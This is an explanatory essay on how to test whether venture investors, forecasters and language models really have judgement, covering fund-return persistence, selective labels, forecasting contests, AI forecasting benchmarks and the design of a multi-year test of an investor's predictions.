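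They illustrate this with 60 firms that each make two investments, where half of the 120 investments succeed. If every investment had the same 50% chance, we would expect about 15 firms to have no successes, 30 to have one and 15 to have two. Suppose the numbers are 20, 20 and 20 instead. With enough firms, a split like this would show that some have better chances than others. It would fit chances spread evenly between 0 and 100%, in which case a firm with two successes has a 75% chance of succeeding next time, but only a 70% chance of really being among the best third of firms. We can therefore learn that firms differ long before we can tell which ones are good.

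The full model uses 1,924 funds from 831 firms and works with returns over a fund's ten-year life, on a logarithmic scale:

fund's return = average return + 10γ + (η₁ + … + η₁₀) + ε

- γ is the firm's lasting yearly advantage over other firms.
- Each η is a good or bad year that affects all the funds the firm is running at the time.
- ε is everything peculiar to the one fund.

If two funds from the same firm never overlap, only γ can make their returns resemble each other. The more years they overlap, the more the η terms add to the resemblance, so the researchers can estimate each part. On average, overlap explained about 44% of the apparent persistence.

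Some differences did last. A venture firm better than 75% of its rivals could expect to earn 6.6 percentage points a year more, after fees, than one better than only 25% of them. But individual funds' returns varied so much that these differences were hard to see. The total variance of venture funds' returns was 6.933, of which lasting differences made up 0.243, overlap 0.675 and noise 6.015. A single fund's return is therefore about 3.5% signal. If we average N funds that don't overlap, the signal's share of the variance rises to

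0.243 / (0.243 + 6.690/N)

This is 15% after five funds and reaches half only after about 28. Korteweg and Sørensen estimate that an outsider would need a record of 25 or more funds to identify the best venture firms with reasonable certainty. A firm that started one fund every three years would take 75 years to reach 25, and because the funds would overlap, they would be less informative than the formula assumes. Most venture firms in the data had run only one fund.

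| Past funds | Chance that a venture firm with a top-quarter record really is in the top quarter |
|---|---|
| None (chance alone) | 25% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 50 | 53% |

For buyout firms, five past funds raise the chance to 47%, because their returns are less noisy.

Even these figures may be too generous, since the model assumes that a firm's advantage never changes, whereas Nanda and colleagues found that it fades. It is also uncertain how much the overlap between funds matters. Korteweg and Sørensen found no sign of persistence in a simple regression limited to funds that didn't overlap, though the sample was small. But Harris and colleagues found that a venture fund's results were still related to those of the firm's fund before last, which would normally overlap with it less.

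γ includes anything that makes one firm's returns consistently better than another's, such as a famous name or a talent for helping founders. It therefore isn't a measure of judgement, although the study's title mentions skill. A client who somehow knew every firm's γ could use it to decide where to invest, but not to tell which firm was best at choosing start-ups.

### The companies an investor turned down

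To isolate judgement, we would like to compare the companies an investor backed with the ones they turned down, but the investor's own decisions determine which results we see. This is called the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in testing AI systems against human decision makers when the only data come from decisions those people have already made.

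Every start-up has two possible results. Call them Y₁ if this investor backs it and Y₀ if the investor declines. We see Y₁ only for the companies the investor backed, and at best Y₀ for the rest. The difference between the two groups is

average Y₁ of backed − average Y₀ of declined = selection + effect of backing

where

selection = average Y₁ of backed − average Y₁ of declined

effect of backing = average Y₁ of declined − average Y₀ of declined

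Suppose 20% of the companies an investor backs succeed, and 8% of those the investor declines do. If 15% of the declined companies would have succeeded with the investor's money and help, five points of the 12-point gap come from selection and seven from backing. But nobody can observe that 15%, so the same records would also fit an investor with no selection skill, if backing would have raised the declined companies' success rate to 20%.

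Following up declined companies, as Jang and Kaplan did for the Chicago fund, is still useful when the effect of backing is likely to be small. But in work they cite on British start-ups, Gonzalez-Uribe and colleagues found that companies a venture firm examined closely tended to do better even if the firm didn't invest. If close examination itself helps companies, perhaps by giving founders useful criticism, it may explain some of the gap between the companies the Chicago fund scored and those it never scored.

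### A partial remedy from the bail courts

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. We learn whether a defendant would fail to appear in court only if the judge releases them. An algorithm that recommends releasing someone the judge jailed may be right, but there is no result to check it against.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a 2018 study of New York City. Some judges there release many more defendants than others, and cases are assigned to judges almost at random. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and have an algorithm choose which of them to jail.

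Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 100 fail to appear. The algorithm then picks out the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to be jailed instead. If 50 of those 100 were among the 135 who failed to appear, 85 of the remaining 800 failed to appear. That is 15 fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people jailed. The outcomes are all known because the lenient judge released all 900.

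This method can only test decisions to jail more people than the lenient judge did. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made all the decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. They estimated that the algorithm could cut crime (here, mainly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

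An equivalent test for investors would start with someone who backs many start-ups, let a rule discard some of them, and compare the rest with the picks of a choosier investor. It would work less well for three reasons:

- **Investors decline almost everything.** Judges release most defendants, but the average venture firm backs about four of every 200 companies it screens. The rule could discard some of those four, but the test couldn't show whether it would have found a winner among the other 196.
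- **Start-ups don't reach investors at random.** If the choosier investor has a better reputation, their companies may have been more promising from the start.
- **It matters who says yes.** A defendant's behaviour probably depends little on which judge released them, but a start-up may do better with one investor's help than with another's.

A large venture firm could reduce the last two problems by assigning pitches to its partners at random and giving every company it backs the same support. It would still learn nothing about the companies that all its partners would decline, unless it funded a few of them by lottery.

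### When the cause of success matters

A pension fund may not care whether a venture firm succeeds through judgement, access or help, as long as the success continues. Nanda and colleagues point out that clients would still want to invest with past winners even if the winners' only advantage was access. But clients need to know how fragile that advantage is. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Shi and colleagues, which found that well-connected venture firms did better than others during booms but not during busts.

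A founder may prefer an investor with a famous name and useful contacts to one with better judgement, because the founder already believes in the company and wants it to succeed.

The cause matters much more to someone who wants to use the investor's judgement elsewhere. Suppose a new fund hires a partner from a famous firm to choose its start-ups. The partner may bring some access, since Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf found that most of the persistence in venture capital performance comes from individual partners, not their firms. But the best founders may no longer return the partner's calls, and the new fund's name won't attract other investors. A member of the public who copies the partner's opinions about which technologies will succeed gets no access or help, so they can benefit only from the partner's judgement.

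## What forecasting contests show about people and models

Access and help matter much less in a forecasting contest than in venture capital. Entrants state the probability that something will happen by a given date, and the organisers score every answer by a rule they announced in advance. Nobody needs a founder's permission to answer, and entrants can rarely do anything to make the event happen.

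### Why contests are a better test than investment records

All entrants in a forecasting contest can answer the same questions, so differences in deal flow needn't affect how they compare. The organisers also learn what happened however likely an entrant thought the event was, which removes the problem of selective labels. No single answer can dominate a record the way one company can dominate a venture fund's returns, because the Brier score for a question can't be worse than 1.

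Contests can also include many questions. Suppose one forecaster always says 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 70% for half of the questions and 30% for the rest, is perfectly calibrated, and has an expected score of 0.21. A test with 80% power needs about 165 independent questions to distinguish them, and a contest can include that many in a year. Detecting the skill of a fund manager with an information ratio of 0.5 would take 31 years of returns at the same power.

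Luck can still decide who wins. The winner among 1,000 entrants will usually be lucky as well as good, and a large prize for first place tempts people to exaggerate their confidence, since extreme forecasts raise the chance of finishing first, as well as last. Questions about the same war or election aren't independent, so a contest may need many more than 165 questions to separate skill from luck.

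### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the 1980s from experts who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rate rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert gave a probability for each.

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported that experts forecast poorly. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Specialists did hardly better than experts from other fields who followed the news. The best human forecasters explained at most about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 25 to 30% for simple rules that extended recent trends and 47% for more elaborate statistical models.

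Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. But even the better group didn't beat the trend rules, so the study's results are mostly consistent with Meehl's findings about psychologists and parole boards.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services started a four-year tournament with about 500 questions on world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

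The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them a short course in probability. Random assignment makes the project much better evidence about what improves judgement than a comparison of successful and unsuccessful investors. The course improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Teams consistently beat individuals, according to *Not So Fast*, a post by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project.

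At the end of each year, the researchers picked out the most accurate 2% and called them superforecasters. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the first group had an average Brier score of 0.25 in the year they were chosen for, compared with 0.37 for everyone else. (These are on Brier's original scale and would be 0.125 and 0.185 on the scale used for the start-ups.) The group's first-year scores partly reflect luck, because the researchers used them to choose the group. The gap grew in later years, which are a fairer test.

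Forecasters' scores in one year had a correlation of about 0.65 with their scores in the next, and about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2%. If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would keep only about 27% of them there. The most likely explanation for the higher figure is that the researchers had put the superforecasters into teams with one another, which helped them stay ahead. An investor's reputation can similarly help them stay ahead by bringing in better deals. Even 27% would be far more than the 2% expected from luck, so this is much clearer evidence of lasting individual skill than anyone has found for venture capitalists.

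### What the best forecasters do

Tetlock and Gardner describe a method that uses both systematic analysis and intuition. A good forecaster starts with a base rate, adjusts it for the details of the case, and keeps revising the estimate as news arrives.

Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a president will lose office within six months, and 20% of similar leaders lose office each year. If the risk is steady, the base rate for six months is 1 − √0.8, or about 11%. Then a corruption scandal breaks, and the forecaster judges that such scandals are twice as common when a leader is about to fall as when they aren't. This doubles the odds and raises the forecast to 19%. If three months pass without further news, the base rate for the remaining three months is 5%, and the forecast should fall to about 10%.

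The base rate and the arithmetic are systematic. The judgement that the scandal doubles the odds is probably intuitive, as is the choice of which leaders to count as similar. The method limits the damage a bad intuition can do, because the intuition has to move the forecast away from a sensible starting point.

Someone who made the first forecast and never revised it would be nine points too high by the halfway point. This is one reason frequent updating helps even when there is no news. Tetlock and Gardner found that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicted who would become a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence did. Part of this link may reflect effort, since people who often revise their forecasts also read more about the questions.

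### How much of the advantage is less noise?

A forecaster can improve by finding more useful information, by correcting a bias such as overestimating the chance of change, or by being less noisy. Noise is variation in someone's forecasts that has nothing to do with what happens. It is the same fault that the lens model measures as inconsistency. If an event's true chance given the available information is p, and a forecaster's answer is p plus a random error that averages zero, then

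expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + variance of the error

An error with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points therefore adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the score. With that much error, the earlier forecaster who could tell 70% events from 30% ones would score no better than someone who always said 50%.

Satopää and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used a statistical model to break down the Good Judgment Project's improvements in accuracy. Roughly half of the improvement came from less noise, and the rest was divided about equally between less bias and more information. Noise reduction was an important part of the gains from training and teamwork, and of the superforecasters' advantage over other people. The exact shares depend on the model's assumptions, because nobody can observe the true chance of a one-off event.

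This is encouraging for investors who lack unusual insight, because some noise is easy to remove. Averaging the independent forecasts of four equally noisy partners cuts the variance of the random error to a quarter, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all four share.

### A contest to predict crowdfunding

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ran a contest much closer to choosing start-ups than forecasting political events is. They took 30 US technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to new products, usually in return for receiving one. People and 19 language models (AI systems that read and write text) predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before the results were known.

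Everyone worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, with the order reversed the second time, making 870 comparisons. The researchers then ranked the projects by how many comparisons each won. They divided the same 870 comparisons among 346 managers, who did about three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects by hand, on camera and without using the internet.

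The first column of the table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. The last gives the amount raised by a forecaster's top five projects as a share of the most that any five raised. The bottom row shows the results for a simple rule that nobody entered. The rule is that physical products will raise more than apps, websites and software. Its figures come from applying it to the published list of projects, treating projects of the same kind as tied.

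| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| "Physical products first" | 0.63 | 69% | 42% |

Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and comparing the best of 19 models with the best of three people slightly favours the models. But OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's high score was not just luck. In a second contest with 26 new projects and no human entrants, the models' correlations were slightly lower, but the best models from the first contest were again among the best.

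The simple rule ordered the projects better than every human did. The comparison is unfair, because a good rule is easy to find once the results are available. Still, the rule isn't obscure, since Kickstarter's visitors mostly want to buy things. An investor used to preferring software, which is cheap to sell to millions of customers, could easily go wrong there. The models may have beaten the investors largely through greater knowledge of crowdfunding, or by giving that knowledge more weight. Their instructions also told them to act as expert crowdfunding analysts, while the managers' instructions didn't mention crowdfunding (although the summaries could include a heading about it).

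The last column depends almost entirely on two projects. A keyboard accessory and a vacuum cleaner together raised $911,000, about 69% of the total for all 30. Any forecaster with both in their top five captured at least 78% of the possible money, and one who missed either captured at most 66%. Two big winners are too few to test the ability to spot them, so the managers' 85% shows little more than that they ranked both highly. Still, someone choosing five projects at random would include both only about 2% of the time.

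Money pledged is also different from an investor's return. Kickstarter's backers are customers, so a project can raise a lot of money and still lose money on every unit, and nobody in the contest had to decide whether a share of the company was worth its price. The study is good evidence that some models can rank new products by popular appeal better than people with general business experience. It is much weaker evidence about professional venture capitalists, because it included only three investors, all current MBA students or recent graduates.

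### Predicting success from a founder's CV

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test and uses an outcome that venture capitalists care about. It contains profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly of US companies started between 2010 and 2018. A founder counts as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or if it went public or was acquired at a valuation above $500 million. Nine language models predicted each founder's success or failure from their education and career history.

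The researchers included enough successes to make the base rate 9%, compared with 1.9% in the real world. This makes a model's hit rate look better than it would be in practice. We can convert it using

odds of success among picks = base-rate odds × (share of successes picked / share of failures picked)

if the fraction on the right stays the same when the base rate changes. The last column below does this for three of the models. The figures for investors go the other way. Chen and colleagues estimated them from real investments, and Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, give the equivalents at a 9% base rate.

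| | Hit rate at 9% base rate | Share of successes found | Hit rate at 1.9% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 16% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 3% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 69% | 3% |
| Y Combinator | 14% | not given | 3.2% |
| Leading venture firms | 23% | not given | 5.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that several models outperform leading venture firms. However, the investors never saw these profiles. Their hit rates come from the companies they funded, which depended on who approached them, what else they could afford and which founders accepted their money. The firms may also have turned down a likely success because the price was too high. The table therefore compares a model's ability to sort CVs with the results of a whole investment business, so it doesn't show which has better judgement.

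### Could the models have remembered the answers?

The founders in VCBench had already succeeded or failed before the models were trained, so a model might recognise a famous founder and recall what happened. Chen and colleagues removed names, employers, places and dates to prevent this. They tested the changes by asking models to identify 300 of the successful founders. A model without web access named 17% of them correctly before the changes and 1.3% after.

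A small leak could still matter for a model that makes very few picks. DeepSeek-V3 found about 24 of the 810 successes. If it recognised 1.3% of the 810, that would be about 11 people, or nearly half of its correct picks. The same leak would account for fewer than one in ten of GPT-4o's correct picks. Chen and colleagues read the models' reasoning for one part of the data and found no sign of recognition, but a model may associate a career history with success without being able to name the person.

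Web search makes this problem worse. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved what four search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open. They repeated the searches after the answers were known, asking only for pages from before the event. For up to 92% of the questions, these later results all but revealed the answer, partly because websites update old pages without changing the date. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) avoid this by letting models search only a fixed archive of old Reddit posts. Even then, if a model was trained after the event, its training data may contain the answer.

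The crowdfunding contest doesn't have this weakness, since nobody knew the results when the forecasts were made. In that respect, its 30 projects are more convincing evidence than VCBench's 9,000 founders.

### People and AI systems at the end of 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between people and AI systems, known as bots, on questions whose outcomes aren't yet known. A typical question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots, which it picks by their performance on other questions.

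For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave the actual outcome / probability the professionals gave it)

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did.

| Contest | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
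| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). The two teams may still differ in skill, because the contest could easily have missed a modest advantage for either side. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap would have had to be about nine points or more for the contest to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The contest would probably have detected an advantage as large as the one the professionals had in 2025.

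Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, presumably because the weaker bots had less information or shared the same biases, and averaging doesn't fix either problem.

AI systems have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in August 2026 a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), they held the top two when the contest ended in September. No AI system had won before. The large field makes these results sound slightly more impressive than they are, because many entrants answer few questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130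 entrants in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people who mostly worked alone and did little updating. These criticisms are fair, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also pointed to the professionals' large lead at Metaculus, but the 2026 results no longer support that argument.

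The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that settle within a few months. A year and a half earlier, they were clearly worse.

### Is a language model using intuition?

It is hard to say whether a language model uses intuition. A model can write out its reasons before answering, which resembles systematic analysis, but Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that its conclusion may not follow from its written steps. People also can't fully trace how a model gets from a project summary to a verdict. A single answer is therefore more like an angel investor's gut feeling than a scorecard. It may not even be mechanical combination, because Csaszar and colleagues ran most of their models at a setting that allows different answers to the same question.

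The procedure around the model can still be systematic. In the crowdfunding contest, the researchers used a fixed set of instructions, made 870 comparisons and counted the wins. Anyone with the same model could repeat those steps. Wittman's scale applied a similar procedure to psychiatrists' impressions. The contest's procedure also gave the models an advantage over the three investors, who had to rank the projects in one go, because counting wins across 58 comparisons per project averages out a lot of noise. The managers' comparisons were combined in the same way and still did badly, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the models' success.

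A model can also write rules that are then applied without it. Mahesh and colleagues gave a model 120 founder profiles from VCBench, half of them successful, and asked it to write rules in computer code. One rule checks whether a founder went to a top-50 university and has already sold a company or taken one public. A statistical formula then combined the rules that worked. This is systematic analysis, since anyone can read the code and it always gives the same answer. The combined rules had a hit rate of 37.5%, compared with 30% for asking GPT-4o directly, though GPT-4o did slightly better on a measure that also counts how many successes it found. The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the researchers tested them on the same founders they had used to choose which rules to keep.

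Whether we call a model's judgement intuition probably matters less to an investor than its ability to judge thousands of past or present companies in a day without tiring. This makes any intuition it has much easier to test than a person's, and also gives investors a cheap new benchmark.

### Does skill in contests carry over to investing?

A good forecaster has some of the abilities an investor needs, such as starting from base rates and knowing when to be unsure. But forecasting and investing differ in three ways that make the connection between them weaker than it seems.

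Investors have to beat the market price. Every model that Tao and colleagues tested on the saved evidence in ForecastGym was less accurate than the market, so a trader who relied on one would probably have lost money. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on US interest-rate decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market's estimate was in the low 90s, and the cut came. One such success is very weak evidence because the market also expected the cut, but a long run of them would be much stronger.

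Investors also have to turn good forecasts into good bets. In the M6 contest, entrants both forecast the returns on shares and funds and chose portfolios of them. Xu and colleagues cite the contest as highlighting the difference between forecasting well and making profitable decisions.

Finally, the usual scoring rules barely penalise the errors that matter most in venture capital. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of returning 100 times the stake. An investor who puts the chance at 1% expects to break even, when the bet would double their money on average. But this error worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.01², or 0.0001. A test would need about 6,100 such companies to have 80% power to distinguish this investor from one who gave the right probability. A forecaster could therefore win contests for years without showing whether they can recognise such a company.

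In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting two founders who said their AI forecasters were already making money. One said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and the other said theirs was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. If every bet were fair, any strategy would have at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, so the first record would be impressive if an auditor confirmed it. But about 17 in a million gamblers could do it by luck, and they would be the most likely to start a company and present their results at a conference.

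Even a genuine profit of this kind would be evidence about prediction markets, where bets settle quickly and a trader can make hundreds of them. Start-up investors make fewer bets and wait longer for results. Doing well in contests is a good reason to take an investor's probabilities seriously, but we would still need to see probabilities they recorded for start-ups before anyone knew the results.

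## How to design a repeated test of an investor's judgement

An investor might see 200 start-up proposals a year, back 20 of them and claim to choose well. Someone who wants to check this claim, such as a pension fund, needs the investor to estimate each of the 200 proposals' chance of success before anyone knows the results. This is hard with start-ups because they take years to succeed or fail and tend to do so together.

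### Fixing the claim in advance

The claim "I'm a good judge of founders" is too vague to be proved wrong. A testable version might be "The 20 proposals I rate highest each year will succeed 1.5 times as often as the average proposal." If 10% of all proposals succeed, 15% of the top 20 should.

The definition of success should also work for companies the investor declines. For example, a company could count as a success if its shares are worth at least five times the price in the proposal within seven years, judging by a sale, a stock-market listing or a funding round led by a new investor.

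The investor and the pension fund should write down this definition, the benchmark, the pass mark and the date of the final count before the first proposal arrives. Otherwise the investor can pick whichever result looks best. With five unrelated measures of success, each with a 2.5% chance of a lucky pass, someone without skill has a 12% chance of passing at least one. Counting too often also raises the false-alarm rate, from 5% to about 14% if the fund repeats the test every year for five years and stops as soon as the result is significant.

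### Recording every proposal

Each proposal gets a file containing the pitch, the accounts, the asking price and notes from any meeting. The file closes on a set day, and the investor then states the chance of success, the chance of a fiftyfold rise, and how much of an imaginary fund they would stake. They do this before talking to colleagues or deciding whether to invest.

Someone other than the investor must hold the answers, as a public archive did for the crowdfunding contest. Csaszar and colleagues also took precautions against outside help in that contest, such as logging keystrokes and hiding text in the summaries that only an AI system was likely to act on. They dropped 22 of their 368 managers for suspected AI use or for failing attention checks. An investor who claims to have good intuition needs similar supervision, because asking a language model would spoil the test.

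A person who hasn't seen the forecasts looks up all 200 companies on fixed dates, say after 18 months, three years, five years and seven years. They need a rule for companies they can't find. Jang and Kaplan assumed that any company missing from their database had raised no venture capital, which is reasonable as long as the same rule applies to the companies the fund backed.

### Shared luck

The earlier calculation that it takes 316 bets to detect a 15% hit rate assumed that each bet succeeds or fails independently. But a boom helps most of one year's start-ups, and a crash hurts most of them. If an investor makes m bets a year and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ, the number of bets needed rises by a factor of

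1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 bets a year and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so 316 bets become about 916. That would take 46 years instead of 16. Making more bets each year hardly helps, because even 200 bets a year would be equivalent to only about ten independent ones (200 / 20.9).

A correlation of 0.1 is rather pessimistic, because it implies that the success rate typically swings by about 9.5 percentage points from year to year, around an average of 10%. If the typical swing is about four points, the correlation is about 0.02 and the investor needs 436 bets, which would still take 22 years.

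Following the declined proposals removes most of the problem. A boom lifts those companies too, so the pension fund can compare each year's 20 picks with all 200 proposals from the same year instead of with a fixed 10%. The factor then becomes roughly

(1 − ρ) × (1 − share of proposals picked) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The investor now needs about 256 bets, which is fewer than if the outcomes were independent and the fund ignored the declined proposals.

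The fund can improve the test further by using the investor's full ranking of the 200 proposals. In a year with 20 successes and 180 failures, there are 3,600 ways to pair a success with a failure. Someone without skill gives the success the higher probability in half of these pairs, on average. If ratings follow a bell curve, an investor whose top 20 succeed 15% of the time gets about 58% of the pairs right. Detecting this level of skill with 80% power takes about 1,200 proposals, with a pass mark of about 55.5%.

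| Test | Number needed | Years of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 picks a year against a fixed 10%, independent outcomes | 316 picks | 16 |
| The same test with a correlation of 0.1 | 916 picks | 46 |
| 20 picks a year against all 200 from the same year | 256 picks | 13 |
| The order of all 200 proposals | 1,200 proposals | 6 |

The last results arrive seven years after the last forecast, so even the quickest of these tests takes 13 years in all. That test also assumes that the investor can sort mediocre proposals from bad ones as well as they can spot excellent ones. An investor who claims only to spot excellent proposals should choose the test of the top 20.

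Favourites in the same industry can also share luck. If they are all medical companies, a medical boom will lift them above the rest of the pool, so the fund should compare them with other medical proposals. The investor's money may also help the companies that receive it. The fund can check for this by separately scoring the investor's ranking of the 180 declined proposals, which received none of that money.

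### Four judges, one set of files

Beating a random draw doesn't show that the investor is worth paying, because a formula might do it too. So four judges should assess the same files:

- **Unaided intuition.** The investor reads the file and gives a probability by feel.
- **A scorecard.** The investor then marks the founder, market and product from 1 to 5, and a clerk adds the marks.
- **A statistical model.** It uses the facts in the file and the outcomes of earlier proposals, with a schedule for refitting it that nobody can change later.
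- **The model with overrides.** The investor sees the model's probability, changes it if they wish, and writes down why.

The intuitive judgement has to come first, because the investor can't forget a scorecard or a model's answer after seeing it.

In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone followed more than 2,000 entrants in a Nigerian business plan competition for three years. Expert judges had spent 30 to 45 minutes on each plan and marked it on ten criteria. Among the entrants who didn't win a grant, the total marks were unrelated to survival, employment, sales or profits. The closest thing to a gut score was a "capstone" mark for the judge's overall impression, and it didn't predict success either.

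Simple models based on the owner's age, sex, ability and line of business did somewhat better, though they explained less than 15% of the variation in any outcome. Machine learning with 566 possible predictors added little. Even the best models typically identified only about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with 10% for random picks. These results suggest that an investor's scorecard may add little once the obvious rejects have gone. Judges may still be useful at a first look, which the results don't cover because all the entrants had already passed an earlier round that removed the weakest ideas.

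Showing that the investor and the model differ in skill takes longer than showing that either beats chance. Suppose the investor gets 62% of the pairs right and the model gets 58%, and that luck affects their scores similarly, with a correlation of 0.5. A test of one investor would need about 23 years of proposals to show the difference. A test of ten investors, each judging separate proposals, could show with two or three years' worth whether investors like them beat the model on average, but not which of them do.

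### Testing overrides

Overrides are even harder to test if the investor uses them only to change which companies get money. Suppose the investor swaps four companies a year, and the companies they add succeed 20% of the time, while the ones they drop succeed 10% of the time. That would be an impressive skill, but detecting it would take about 200 swaps, or 50 years.

The test is much quicker if the investor adjusts the model's probability for every proposal. Suppose the model gives each one 10%, and the investor correctly raises half of them to 15% and lowers the other half to 5%. Comparing Brier scores would detect the improvement after about 1,100 proposals, or five and a half years.

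The available evidence on adding a second opinion is discouraging. When Csaszar and colleagues averaged the best investor's ranking with the best model's, the combined ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, compared with 0.74 for the model alone. But the investor hadn't seen the model's ranking, so the study didn't test whether a person could correct the model's particular mistakes.

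A firm also has to decide whether one enthusiastic partner can overrule the others' doubts. Some research funders allow this through a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer save a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) studied 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected, and compared ways of choosing a few more to accept. Papers with the highest average marks later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers with one unusually keen reviewer, which did about as well as papers chosen by lottery.

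Wang had to infer reviewers' enthusiasm from their marks. Reviewers with only one golden ticket might use it more carefully, and a partner who has met the founders knows more than a reviewer who has only read a paper. Still, a firm that lets partners overrule one another should record how the companies rescued this way perform compared with those next in the firm's average ranking.

### Scoring forecasts and stakes separately

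The test needs separate scores for discrimination, calibration and returns, because an investor can be good at one and bad at another.

Shared luck distorts measures of calibration more than measures of discrimination, because a boom makes every forecast look too low. If outcomes within a year have a correlation of 0.1, the success rate of 1,200 proposals over six years has a standard error of about four percentage points. A perfectly calibrated investor whose probabilities average 10% could therefore see 6% or 14% of the proposals succeed. A fund shouldn't fail an investor for a gap that size, but it could reasonably object if companies given a 70% chance succeed only 30% of the time.

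Returns also depend on how much an investor bets. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes an experiment in which Haghani and White separated skill at sizing bets from skill at predicting prices. They gave 118 young adults with training in finance $50 each and showed them the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with market prices blacked out. The players could bet on US shares and government bonds on 15 days between 2008 and 2022, and could borrow to bet up to 50 times their money on each.

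The players predicted the direction of the market correctly in only 51.5% of about 2,000 trades. They gained 3.2% on average, and 16% of them lost everything. The size of their bets had almost no relation to how often they were right. They also made 40% more trades in shares than in bonds, although they were right 48% of the time about shares and 56% about bonds.

Haghani and White could then keep the players' predictions and change only the stakes. If everyone had always bet six times their money on shares and eight times on bonds, the average gain would have been 10% and nobody would have gone bust. So the players' staking cost them money, but better staking couldn't have earned them much with such weak forecasts.

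Five veteran traders also played. They skipped about a third of the opportunities, bet heavily on others and gained 130% on average. Elm Wealth attributes this mainly to how they sized their bets, but they were also right 63% of the time. At that rate, a player wins 26 more bets per hundred than they lose, compared with three more at 51.5%, so better forecasting may explain a good deal of the gap. The sample was also very small, with five hand-picked people betting on the same 30 market movements. A simple rule for reading the news would have done about as well as the veterans, though the researchers tested it on days whose results they already knew.

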